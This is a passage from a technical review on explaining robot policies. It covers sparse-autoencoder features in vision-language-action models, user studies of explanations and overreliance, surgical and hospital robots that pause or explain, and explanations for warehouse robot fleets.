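|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 15 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
| π0.5, simulation | 33% | 36% |
| π0.5 on a real arm, stove | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The prompt for OpenVLA included the rule's answer, and the language model kept that answer in 41 of the 48 cases. The language model made the diagnosis easier to read but not more accurate. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the list of concepts, which does not cover all the stages needed to distinguish the types of failure.

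On the real stove task, the notes often confused a failure to grasp the lid with a failure to place it. Features for holding the lid were briefly active even when the robot never grasped it. A note that the lid was held therefore matches the recorded features, and might even be true of the policy if the network had wrongly registered a grasp. But an engineer who relied on that note would inspect the placing movement when the fault was in the grasp. On the cup task, the notes reported a problem in at least six of the eight successful attempts.

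Even if the note were correct, someone would still need to test the cause. They could restart the robot from the same position, suppress the closing feature until the gripper reached the bowl, and see whether the grasp succeeded. The 14 clamping tests on OpenVLA covered arm movements and a turn, but not the gripper, and no clamping was done on the real robot.

### Are the features general or memorised?

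A feature's name helps explain a policy only if the feature means the same thing in new situations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) concluded that few features do. They classified a feature as general if it was active in short bursts across many episodes, and as memorised if it stayed active through a few similar ones.

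| Policy and data | General features | Memorised features | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO (40 simulated tasks) | 188 | 6,987 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 real-world tasks) | 719 | 5,930 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal (10 simulated tasks) | 42 | 9,347 | 99.6% |

Some of the general features had clear effects. One was active when the gripper was lined up above an object. When Swann and colleagues strengthened this feature in simulation, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Many other features had equally clear activation patterns but weak or unpredictable effects.

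Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features comes from Swann and colleagues' method. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a time step into one activation before training the autoencoder, and people named the features by looking at examples. MIND keeps the tokens separate and applies a fixed rule to unseen episodes. But Swann and colleagues did check their hand-labelled general features by eye on held-out episodes. They also tried an autoencoder with separate word tokens and found it less interpretable. That version still averaged the image patches from each camera, so it does not directly test MIND's approach.

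Averaging can destroy information. Grant and colleagues replaced activations with reconstructions from two kinds of autoencoder, one that kept tokens separate and one that averaged the action tokens. π0.5 succeeded in 81% of simulated runs with separate tokens and 3% with averaged ones. But another VLA, X-VLA, did better with averaging (80% against 51%), and for several models the damage disappeared when the researchers inserted the reconstruction in a way that kept what the autoencoder had missed. These runs tested whether the robot could still act, not whether its features are general.

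The two groups also count different things. Swann and colleagues classify every active feature by when it is active. As they acknowledge, this mislabels some general features, such as one for grasping lids of any kind, which counted as memorised because few episodes involve lids. Ahmed and colleagues count only features that match a concept on their list, and make no claim about the rest. On OpenVLA, between 28 and 59 of the 16,384 features in each autoencoder kept their concept labels at unseen starting positions. That is less than 0.4%, about the same as the share that Swann and colleagues called general. Many more features received concept labels on π0.5, but the 4,425 used by the simulation monitor covered only 31 concepts.

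So most of OpenVLA's features may be memorised, while a few dozen are general enough to name. The two groups disagree about whether averaging hid more general features, and neither trained both kinds of autoencoder on the same activations and applied the same test to each. A fair comparison would also need more varied scenes, because MIND's unseen OpenVLA task came from the same set as the training tasks, and in two of the three sets all ten tasks share one basic scene.

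In such similar scenes, a feature named "gripper near the bowl" might actually track the place on the table where the bowl usually stands. Grant and colleagues looked for such fixed positions by recording π0.5's activations during one task and inserting them during another. In simulation, the robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of episodes. On a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm, and the robot went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without the inserted activations, it went to the new position. They conclude that the policy stores movements as fixed coordinates. However, they inserted the activations into the last two layers of the part that generates movements, where the action is nearly complete, so the old path would probably reappear even if earlier layers had computed it from the object's position.

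Moving the objects is also a good test of the features' names. Ahmed and colleagues did this for π0.5 in simulation, shifting objects by up to 13 cm and rotating them by up to 45 degrees. Depending on the task, 42 to 53 concepts had at least one feature whose name still fit on layouts not used to choose it.

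## Do explanations help people predict and supervise robots?

An explanation can match a policy exactly and still not help the person who reads it. A failure note that mentions "gripper closing next" may be accurate, but an operator also has to work out what to do about it. Researchers test explanations on people to see whether they help. The measures used are quite different, and an explanation that does well on one may do badly on another.

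### Liking, trust, prediction and performance

Suppose a worker learns that the supply robot stops when it is unsure of its position. A study could measure any of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the worker does in the study |
|---|---|
| Liking | Rates the explanation as clear, pleasant or satisfying |
| Trust | Rates the robot as reliable |
| Prediction | Watches the robot enter the corridor and predicts whether it will stop |
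| Performance | Finds out why the robot stopped and gets it moving again |

Liking and trust are subjective measures, while prediction and performance are objective because a researcher can mark the answers right or wrong. One participant in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) "felt more pleased when the robot indicated the reason for its mistake and apologised". This is good evidence of liking, but the participant may have been no better at preventing the next mistake.

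Trust also differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. A worker in a hurry, for example, may rely on a robot without trusting it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance by what people do, such as adopting a system's output when it is wrong.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose. They list objective tests and the drawbacks of each. Predictions of the next action are easy to score, but people can often guess them, and the explanation can't mention the next action without giving away the answer. Asking people to identify the agent's overall goal avoids this, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal.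 Researchers can also ask people what would have to change for the agent to act differently.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanation. They would also keep opinion ratings, partly because these may indicate whether people will adopt an explanation.

### The same policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared people's opinions of explanations with their predictions of what a policy would do. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car's policy was a decision tree three questions deep. Participants saw it as a tree diagram, as text generated from a template, as a simplified and indented version of that text, or as a program made of if-else statements. All four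 formats described the policy accurately, so the study tested only how well people could use them.

1. Each participant watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. The same policy produced both videos.
2. They watched four eight-second clips, chose the car's next moves from five options and rated their confidence.
3. They answered the same four questions again with the explanation in front of them.
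4. They rated the explanation.

The main score combines accuracy with confidence:

score = Σ c(after) δ(after) − Σ c(before) δ(before)

Here δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who changes a wrong answer at confidence 0.4 to a right one at confidence 0.8 gains 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 points. The highest possible total is 8.

| Comparison | Estimated advantage | Standard error |
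|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of four, tree over simplified text | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| Right answers out of four, tree over template text | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| Score, tree over simplified text | 2.52 | 0.56 |
| Score, program over simplified text | 1.41 | 0.56 |

One more right answer out of four is a large improvement, yet people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program. Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people found text more usable, but they report an advantage over the tree only on this rating. The program scored below the other three formats on ease of use, and format made no significant difference to trust. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' participants in the search-and-rescue game had no significant preference for the explanations that helped them most.

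Compared with the tree and the program, the simplified text worked better for people with little computing experience than for people with more. The paper doesn't make clear whether people with little experience did better with the text than with the tree, or whether the gap only narrowed. More experienced people also saw less advantage in text over programs. However, only 46 participants reported any computing experience, and they rated it themselves.

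Participants who saw the car crash had a significantly worse attitude towards it, but they rated the explanation as no less useful or easy to use, and their prediction scores did not differ significantly. The crash may also have reduced trust, but the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test, so Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no conclusion.

Nobody answered the questions twice without an explanation, so the study can't show how much people improved just by seeing the clips again. The comparison between formats is still sound because everyone saw the clips twice, but it may not apply to larger policies, whose trees are harder to read.

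### Confident wrong answers

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 people recruited online saw four types of explanation and answered four questions about each, choosing the agent's goal from the list. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

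| Explanation | Right goal | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video beat chance for every goal. The reward forecast did well mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life, because only that goal had negative rewards and people could recognise it from the minus sign.

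The sentence about the next action barely helped people, although they thought they understood it almost as well as the video. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers based on saliency maps, but only 24% of those answers were right.

The test disadvantaged the saliency map and the sentence, which explain one action rather than a long-term goal. The maps came from a method that *Explain Your Move* introduced and tested in chess, where the next move is what matters. Towers and colleagues also had no group without an explanation, so it is unclear how well people would have done from the game image alone.

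### Finding a fault and choosing a repair

A person who has to restart a stopped robot needs to know what went wrong and what to do about it. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested people's understanding of both, using a simulated Fetch robot (which has wheels and one arm) that had to move objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot failed for six reasons, some visible in the scene and some hidden in its software or hardware.

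The analysis covered 70 non-experts recruited online, after Das and colleagues excluded ten people who had identified everything correctly without help. Participants first diagnosed six failures with no explanation. They then diagnosed twelve more, with one of four types of explanation or none:

- The failed action alone: "Robot could not find the object."
- The failed action and its cause, for instance that the object is hidden from view.
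- The failed action and the last successful one, for instance that the robot had finished scanning.
- All three pieces of information.

People identified the cause significantly better with explanations that included it than with no explanation or with the failed action alone. Identifying the cause is partly a test of reading, because "the object is hidden from view" contains the answer. Choosing the repair requires a further step, such as realising that someone has to move whatever is in the way, and the evidence that explanations help with this was weaker. Explanations that included the cause improved people's choice of repair compared with no explanation (p = 0.007), but the overall test across conditions fell short of significance. For the last successful action, the overall effect on choosing a repair was clearly not significant (p = 0.25).

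The fullest explanations did best overall. They were especially useful for hidden faults, which people could not have diagnosed from the pictures.

In a second experiment, with 41 people, a neural network generated explanations of failures in an office it had not been trained on. People who saw these explanations identified the causes of failures significantly better than people who saw none. They also chose repairs better, but this improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.06), whereas the improvement with explanations written by the researchers was just significant (p = 0.04). Das and colleagues consider the two kinds of explanation equally effective, but with 12 to 15 people per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a substantial difference.

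They had trained ten versions of the network, which on average produced exactly the right sentence in about 82% of the office cases. They used the version that did best on those same cases, and did not report separately how well people did when the network's sentence was wrong.

### Learning a policy from mistakes

People can also learn a robot's policy from examples. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried two techniques from school teaching. In self-explanation, learners put their reasoning into words. With erroneous examples, they find and correct the mistake in a wrong solution.

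Thirty-nine people recruited online learned the policies of two simulated robots in small grid worlds. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package and avoid mud, and the other could pick up a skateboard to save energy. Everyone watched the same demonstrations and then practised on new maps. The control group predicted the robot's route. A second group also explained its predictions, and a third received a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. All 39 participants took a test straight afterwards, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

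None of Narayan's six hypotheses held. The type of practice made no significant difference to how many routes people predicted correctly, the cost of their wrong routes, how much they felt they had learned, or how taxing they found the task. The abstract nevertheless says the findings suggest better retention, because the two new groups improved on average between the tests while the control group got worse. Those differences were far from significant (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for cost). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group also did not return, compared with two of 14 in the control group, which could have distorted the comparison.

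The study doesn't show that the techniques are useless either. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and possibly 40. People who reasoned about the costs and rewards of different routes did better than most others, but only one to four people used each of the other reasoning styles.

### Do people follow a wrong robot because it gives a reason?

A direct test would compare how often people go along with the same wrong move when the robot gives a fluent reason and when it gives none. Some experiments come close. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) had a robot guide people through a simulated office by an obviously roundabout route. An emergency then began, and the robot pointed to one exit while a crowd ran towards another.

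| The robot's message | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| The invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Each group had about 60 people, and the group with no message came from an earlier experiment. Only the last two messages were significantly better than no message, so we can't conclude from this experiment that an empty reason works. The most persuasive message was misleading, since both exits were equally far away. But people lost nothing by following the robot, so the experiment tested persuasion more than overreliance. A longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

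*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) showed 176 people online a video in which a home healthcare robot tells a user to take medication at 4 pm, although the user remembers 5 pm. When questioned, the robot either repeats the time or explains that someone changed the schedule on an iPad through the family's shared account. The detailed explanation did not increase compliance.

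Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's. The difference between those who got the detailed explanation (63%) and those who didn't (73%) was not significant. The explanation did change what people thought had happened. Half of those without it blamed the user, for instance for misremembering, compared with 22% of those who got it. Another 35% of those who got it thought someone else had changed the schedule. Wang and colleagues warn of overtrust, but the video doesn't show which time was right, and the participants were deciding for a fictional person.

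Better-controlled evidence comes from research on language models. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics exam problems that were too hard for them to check. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and each condition had 25 people. The acceptance rates below for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's published precision and recall.

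| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

One-sided explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase for wrong answers was small, about five judgements in a hundred, and could be chance. Palod and colleagues write that these explanations increased "false trust", but their measure of it, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47%) when people saw only the answer. Explanations that argue both for and against an answer look more promising. A robot could give one by saying "I stopped because a person was near" and adding that it has also stopped in this corridor when nobody was there.

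*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), which is also not about robots, looked at cases where people started with the right answer and the AI then suggested a wrong one. Across all types of explanation, people without AI experience switched to the wrong answer 40% of the time, and people with experience did so 32% of the time.

Wrong explanations may also lead people to underrate a robot. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, put 232 people through a simulated drive in which some of the car's explanations contained errors. The driving was identical, but people rated it worse when the explanations were wrong. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports that their average comfort with relying on the car fell from 4.6 with accurate explanations to 3.5 with a low level of error and 2.7 with a high level. An operator might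 therefore take over from a robot that is working properly because a language model has misdescribed what the robot is doing.

### When people want an explanation

People would soon ignore a robot that explained every movement. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos of seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and tasks the robot could not do, and asked whether and how the robot should communicate. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except normal, successful behaviour. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations. The researchers found no significant correlation between these preferences and personal traits such as general attitude towards robots.

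People want different explanations depending on what they have just seen a robot do. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) showed 372 people video of a robot that failed to hand over a cup because the cup was slightly out of reach. They wanted an explanation in all six versions. They wanted to know why the robot had disobeyed when it shook its head without moving its arm, and what it was trying to do when it kept moving its arm.

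These studies record what people ask for, which may not be what helps them. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount with or without an explanation of the refusal, but recovered better over time with one.

*Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation from a simulated firefighting robot. One broke down the factors behind each decision, and the other added a general rule about such decisions. Among 40 people, nearly all aged 19 to 24, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two kinds. Pandeva concludes that they are comparably effective. But everyone received some explanation, so the experiment can't show that either kind helped, and groups of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate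 difference.

### Online participants and trained operators

Most participants in these experiments were paid online, had never used the robot, and typically spent 15 to 20 minutes on the task. Their answers did not affect what any robot did. Such studies are useful for comparing explanations under equal conditions, as with the tree and the text on the highway, but they are a poor guide to how an operator will respond after seeing many explanations over weeks of work. Tambwekar and Gombolay note that people might come to prefer a different format after several days' use. They also suggest that trust may have failed to vary because participants did not feel the consequences of a crash.

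Experienced operators are hard to recruit. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) included only five among its 27 participants. The study examined supervision but did not test explanations. Participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore tunnels and could redirect it once per mission. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened.

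The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the more experienced participants, who gave the robot longer to solve the problem itself. The analysis seems to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the difference is less certain than the reported p-values indicate.

If the difference is real, a message such as "I am looking for another way round" might stop a novice from intervening too soon, while an experienced operator would have waited anyway. An experiment with only novices would then show a larger benefit than a trained team would get.

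## How are explanations used with surgical and hospital robots?

Most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2026). The surgeon controls every movement, so there is no policy to explain. Learned surgical policies run on prototype robots, which mostly operate on artificial tissue or tissue removed from animals.

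### What learned surgical robots can do

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained a low-cost robot arm to find the trailing thread during stitching, grasp it and pull it taut, as a surgical assistant would. Their best policy, the VLA π0, worked with a surgeon on a silicone model of skin and completed 23 of 25 stitches. In a stricter test, where nobody could nudge the thread towards the gripper, it succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts.

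Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a policy on live rabbits. The policy controlled two robot arms and removed the appendix, including making the cut with electric current, in three of four animals. A surgeon supervised and pressed a key to set each phase, such as lifting or cutting, because the program meant to recognise the phases agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of steps. In the fourth rabbit, a safety program stopped the robot at hand-over because of a joint limit, and the team finished the operation by hand.

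Neither study reports any explanation of the robot's actions. Wang and colleagues sorted failures by eye into sideways misses, depth errors and attempts that made no sense. π0 made depth errors in 20% of attempts with both cameras, and in 40% when trained without the side camera. The side camera therefore probably supplies much of the depth information, but this doesn't explain any particular miss by the two-camera version.

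Longer procedures are harder. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) reports that a vision-language-action (VLA) model for medical robots averaged 64% success across the 29 steps of a suturing sequence on animal tissue, and completed only 25% of attempts at a suturing benchmark from start to finish. The training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations, so it would be of limited use for training a system to explain failures.

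### Instructions that drive the robot

Some surgical robots produce text while they work. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, built a system with two networks, in which the upper one gives the lower one instructions in words. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), and a news summary, *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, describe how it works:

1. Every three seconds, the upper network receives the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the surgical area.
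2. It outputs a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag for whether a correction is needed.
3. The flag determines which of the two instructions goes to the lower network.
4. The lower network combines that instruction with camera images and outputs about two seconds of movement.

The robot completed all 17 clipping and cutting steps on each of eight gallbladders removed from pigs, pausing for people to load clips and change tools. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 63%.

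SRT-H's instructions are inputs to its lower network, so changing one can change the robot's movement, whereas changing an explanation written afterwards doesn't affect anything the robot did. People can use this to correct the robot, and The Robot Report gives the example of a spoken correction, "move the left arm a bit to the left". The log of instructions accurately records what the lower network received, even when an instruction was a mistake. It doesn't fully explain the movement, because the lower network also uses the images to work out exactly where to place a clip.

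The text also leaves out why the upper network chose an instruction. Its training data contained the names of steps and corrections but no reasons. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *ImitateCholec* that the team recorded each step separately, so the folder names could serve as labels. To record recoveries, they deliberately started with the instruments in the wrong place. In one video on the project page, the clip applier moves to clip both tubes, and the upper network corrects it so that it clips only one. The network chooses corrections from 18 classes of motion, so its instruction can give a direction but not the reason, which is that a second tube was in the way. Someone who later read only the instructions would miss that reason, though a surgeon watching the screen could see it.

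*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the system's decisions as interpretable because of its language interface. That description fits the link between the two networks, but not the upper network's choices. The upper network's accuracy was 97% for the next step, 95% for the flag and 70% for the corrective instruction, but these figures measure only agreement with human labels.

The upper network could also give ordinary-looking instructions in an unusual case. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the tissues because of abnormal anatomy, such as a branching artery. None of the 17 steps is to stop because an artery branches, so the upper network might output "place first clip on left tube" as usual.

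A written protocol can supply some of the reasons for a robot's actions. Surgical teams count sponges before closing a patient to make sure none remain inside, and *SurgeCount* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype robot that does this counting. A vision-language model chooses among 11 learned skills by following a protocol that sets the order of steps, the visual checks and what to do after an error. An explanation could quote the protocol's rule for the next step, though the model might have chosen that step for another reason. The robot also puts each sponge in the next numbered slot of a tray, so a nurse can check the count by looking, without relying on any text.

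### A patrol robot that answers nurses' questions

Hospital robots outside the operating room have less dangerous jobs, but staff still need to know why they raised an alarm or failed to. Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs*, worked with a robot that patrols the geriatric unit of a hospital. It alerts nurses through a phone app if someone has fallen, if a vulnerable patient is standing alone or if a door is closed that should be open. The robot patrolled a real unit, but the explainer is a prototype. It answers a question in four stages:

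1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, summarises the robot's main log entries from the past five minutes.
2. The model identifies the topic of the question, and the program looks up the rules that developers have written in plain language for that topic.
3. The model summarises what this user probably knows, based on earlier questions and use of the app.
4. The model writes an answer from all of this, with more detail for people who know less.

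Gebellí and colleagues recorded two months of logs and simulated questions from three types of user. Their evidence consists of example answers, such as a long explanation given to a new user who asks about a missed "standing patient" alarm. They did not score the answers against the robot's actual reasons, and no nurses used the explainer in the test.

A missed alarm is especially hard to explain because the robot may have logged nothing when it happened. The language model has to infer from the developers' rules which condition for raising an alarm was not met. If the camera failed to detect the patient, the model could draw a plausible but unrelated reason from the rules. Because of the five-minute limit, a nurse who attends to the patient first and asks ten minutes later will get an answer based on the wrong part of the log.

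In a follow-up, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, stored the facts that each user had learned from earlier explanations and estimated the probability that they still remembered them:

P = e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since the explanation and λ sets how fast people forget. If λ is set so that a user has a 90% chance of remembering after one week, the chance after four weeks is about 66%. The system shortens its explanation when the user probably remembers the relevant facts. In simulated conversations with a hospital patrol robot and a kitchen robot, only one design, which wrote a full explanation first and then adapted it, shortened explanations when the user had related knowledge and left them unchanged otherwise.

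That result is about the level of detail, and the researchers left the explanations' effect on users for later work. The memory records what an explanation contained, so a nurse who misunderstood it would still get the short version the next time. Also storing the full explanation would let staff return to it.

### What studies with people have measured

Safe cooperation requires clinicians to understand a robot's states, intentions and limitations, according to the review *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026). One of the more direct tests of how to convey a robot's intentions used an assistive arm, but the participants were not patients. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, recruited 25 people on a university campus to move objects with a joystick while a program guessed which object they wanted and helped steer. The arm's movement was a mixture of the two:

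u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the program's, and α rises with the program's confidence. If the program has high confidence in the wrong object, the arm pulls away from where the person is steering. The researchers compared no feedback with a box drawn around the guessed object, a display of every candidate with its confidence score, and spoken versions of both.

Feedback significantly improved the match between the program's guess and the person's goal, and people made fewer corrections. The display uses the same guess as the controller, so it accurately shows the robot's current goal, though not why the program chose it. More information did not consistently help. In a simple shelving task, 13 of the 25 people preferred to see every candidate, but in a more cluttered sorting task, 12 preferred the single box and four preferred the full display. In both tasks,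 22 preferred some feedback to none.

Studies of surgical robots have mostly measured things other than explanations. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist surgeons, about 70% of which concerned moving the endoscope. The evaluations used artificial tissue, simulation or tissue removed from the body. Many reported that the robot's assistance lowered workload or sped up the work, but this is not evidence about explanations. In one study, a voice-controlled camera confirmed aloud which command it had recognised, so the surgeon could notice a misheard command. The review lists the exchange of information between surgeon and robot among the main unsolved problems.

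*Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* (2026) collected the views of ward nurses at a Singapore hospital that had tried assistive robots but did not use them routinely. Their answers are expectations, which may change with experience. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (2025) asked patients and informal caregivers in a geriatric institution whether they understood a robot's replies. Their answers are useful for designing conversations, but a patient can understand every reply without knowing why the robot acts as it does.

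### When a robot pauses while handling tissue

Suppose a robot is pulling a piece of tissue into position and pauses. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, built a prototype that hands over to a person when it is likely to fail. Five networks, trained on the same simulated data from different random starting points, each predict how the gripper should move. The program averages their predictions and measures how far apart they are:

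V = (1/5) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − p̄‖²

Here pᵢ is the change of position that network i predicts, and p̄ is the average. The amount of disagreement was a poor guide to whether the robot would succeed. The change in disagreement after the first step was a much better guide, because disagreement tended to fall more in successful attempts. The robot therefore asks for help if V falls by less than 0.31.

The robot continues if V falls from 0.9 to 0.4 but asks for help if V falls from 0.3 to 0.2, even though its networks agree more closely in the second case. "I stopped because I was uncertain" is therefore a misleading explanation. An accurate one would be "my predictions did not converge enough after the first step."

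The researchers ran 40 trials on chicken and beef, many of them deliberately difficult. The robot would have failed in 21 of them without help. With this rule, it asked for help 23 times, 19 of which were necessary, and two trials ended in failure.

When a robot pauses during a procedure, the surgeon must decide whether to take over, which depends on why it paused. The prototypes described above pause for different reasons, and a fixed message for each reason could identify it. The messages in this table are illustrations, not output from the systems.

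| Cause | Prototype | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions did not converge | Thompson and colleagues' tissue robot | "Likely to fail. Please take over." |
| The arm is at a joint limit | Yee and colleagues' appendectomy robot | "Left arm at joint limit. Reposition." |
| The robot needs a clip | SRT-H | "Load next clip." |

The message should appear without the surgeon having to ask. During stitching, for example, both of the surgeon's hands are busy with instruments. A surgeon who asked about a cut as it began would also probably get a generated answer only after the cut had finished. The patrol robot's explainer took four to five seconds, while the policy applied electric current for only 3.0 to 4.6 seconds in the three completed rabbit operations.

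An uncertainty estimate helps only if the surgeon knows how often its warnings are right. In Thompson and colleagues' trials, 83% of the robot's requests for help were necessary, but more than half of the attempts would have failed without help. If only 5% of attempts would fail and the warning's error rates stayed the same, fewer than one request in five would be necessary. The warning may also work less well on a new task. When the researchers used the same threshold for a two-armed task, the robot asked for help seven times in ten trials and needed it once.

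A picture of the robot's intended next step could also help the surgeon. The tissue robot already computes its next movement and has the target shape of the tissue, so a display could draw both over the camera image. The surgeon could then see if the robot was about to pull in the wrong direction, without knowing why. Thompson and colleagues leave how to display uncertainty to future work.

After the procedure, a reviewer has time to look for the cause of a warning. The tissue robot's difficult trials involved a poor grasping point, an unfamiliar tissue shape, or a target that required several movements in sequence, such as folding. The warning does not identify which of these was the problem, and each needs a different remedy. A reviewer could repeat the attempt with a better grasping point and see whether the predictions converged. This requires a simulator or similar tissue, because the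 rule depends on how the tissue looks after the first movement. A language model could then write up the results, since the reviewer has time to check each sentence against the record.

The record also has to include what the surgeon did. In Yee and colleagues' system, the surgeon sets the phase of the operation, which is one of the policy's inputs and strongly affects its performance. In simulation, when a program that recognised phases from video supplied them, the share of attempts that reached the tissue and closed the instrument on it without a safety violation fell from 81% to 25%. The explanation "The robot began to cut because the appendix was in position" would be false if the robot began because the surgeon had pressed the key for cutting.

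Hand-written safety rules make part of the review easier. The appendectomy robot applies current only if the policy's request is strong enough and occurs twice in a row, the cutting instrument is closed, the system is armed, and an operator's safety switch allows it. If the current did not flow, the log can show exactly which condition was not met. If it did, the log shows that all five were met, but the reviewer still has to find out why the policy requested current.

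## How are explanations used in warehouses and assembly?

A warehouse robot may stop because of something that happened to another robot several aisles away. Large warehouses can run thousands of robots, and a program plans all their routes, so someone has to examine the whole fleet's plan to explain why one robot stopped. Assembly robots often follow a written sequence of steps, which an explainer can read directly, although it may not show why a step failed.

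### What people ask about robot fleets

For *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) asked experts what they would want a fleet's planning program to explain. They interviewed four people who work with such programs daily, two of them in warehouse automation, and collected questionnaires from ten experts. From the responses, they listed more than 20 kinds of question and an even larger number of possible answers. The table pairs three groups of likely warehouse users with examples adapted from those lists.

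| Who asks | Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on site | Why did this robot stop here? | Another robot ahead of it has broken down |
| Layout designer | Why is there always congestion in this area? | There is a choke point at this location |
| Algorithm developer | Why didn't the robot take the path I expected? | That path would raise the total cost |

Several experts said that a jam usually begins with one event, such as a robot that blocks a path or drives against the traffic. If robot 1 stops, robot 2 has to wait for it, and robot 3 has to wait for robot 2. An engineer standing next to robot 3 would learn little from the true explanation "I am waiting for robot 2", so the explainer has to follow the chain back to robot 1.

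Warehouse planners also must work fast, so they produce good plans without searching for the best one. The experts therefore expected many explanations to concern the planner's shortcuts. For example, a robot may take a detour because the planner discarded a better route too early. To detect this, a program might have to rerun the planner with many different settings, which is slow.

Brandao and colleagues wrote three simple explainers to give the experts something to criticise. The first explains why the robot didn't take the path the user expected. It forces the robot onto that path, plans again and compares the costs. The second tests whether the robot's priority is the reason. It replans with different priorities, halving the range each time, to find the lowest priority at which the expected path becomes optimal. The explanation might be that the robot would have taken that path if its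 priority were above 3. The third looks for changes to the map, such as an added obstacle, that would make the expected path optimal. Several experts objected that such explanations focused on one robot and left out the effects on the others.

The experts were optimistic that explanations would help, but the study collected opinions and did not test whether anyone fixed a fault faster. Brandao and colleagues left studies with warehouse engineers to future work. One interviewee, who worked on mining and transport, doubted that explanations were the most urgent need where people share space with robots, and thought it might be more important for robots to move in ways that people already expect.

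### Fleet plans drawn as a few pictures

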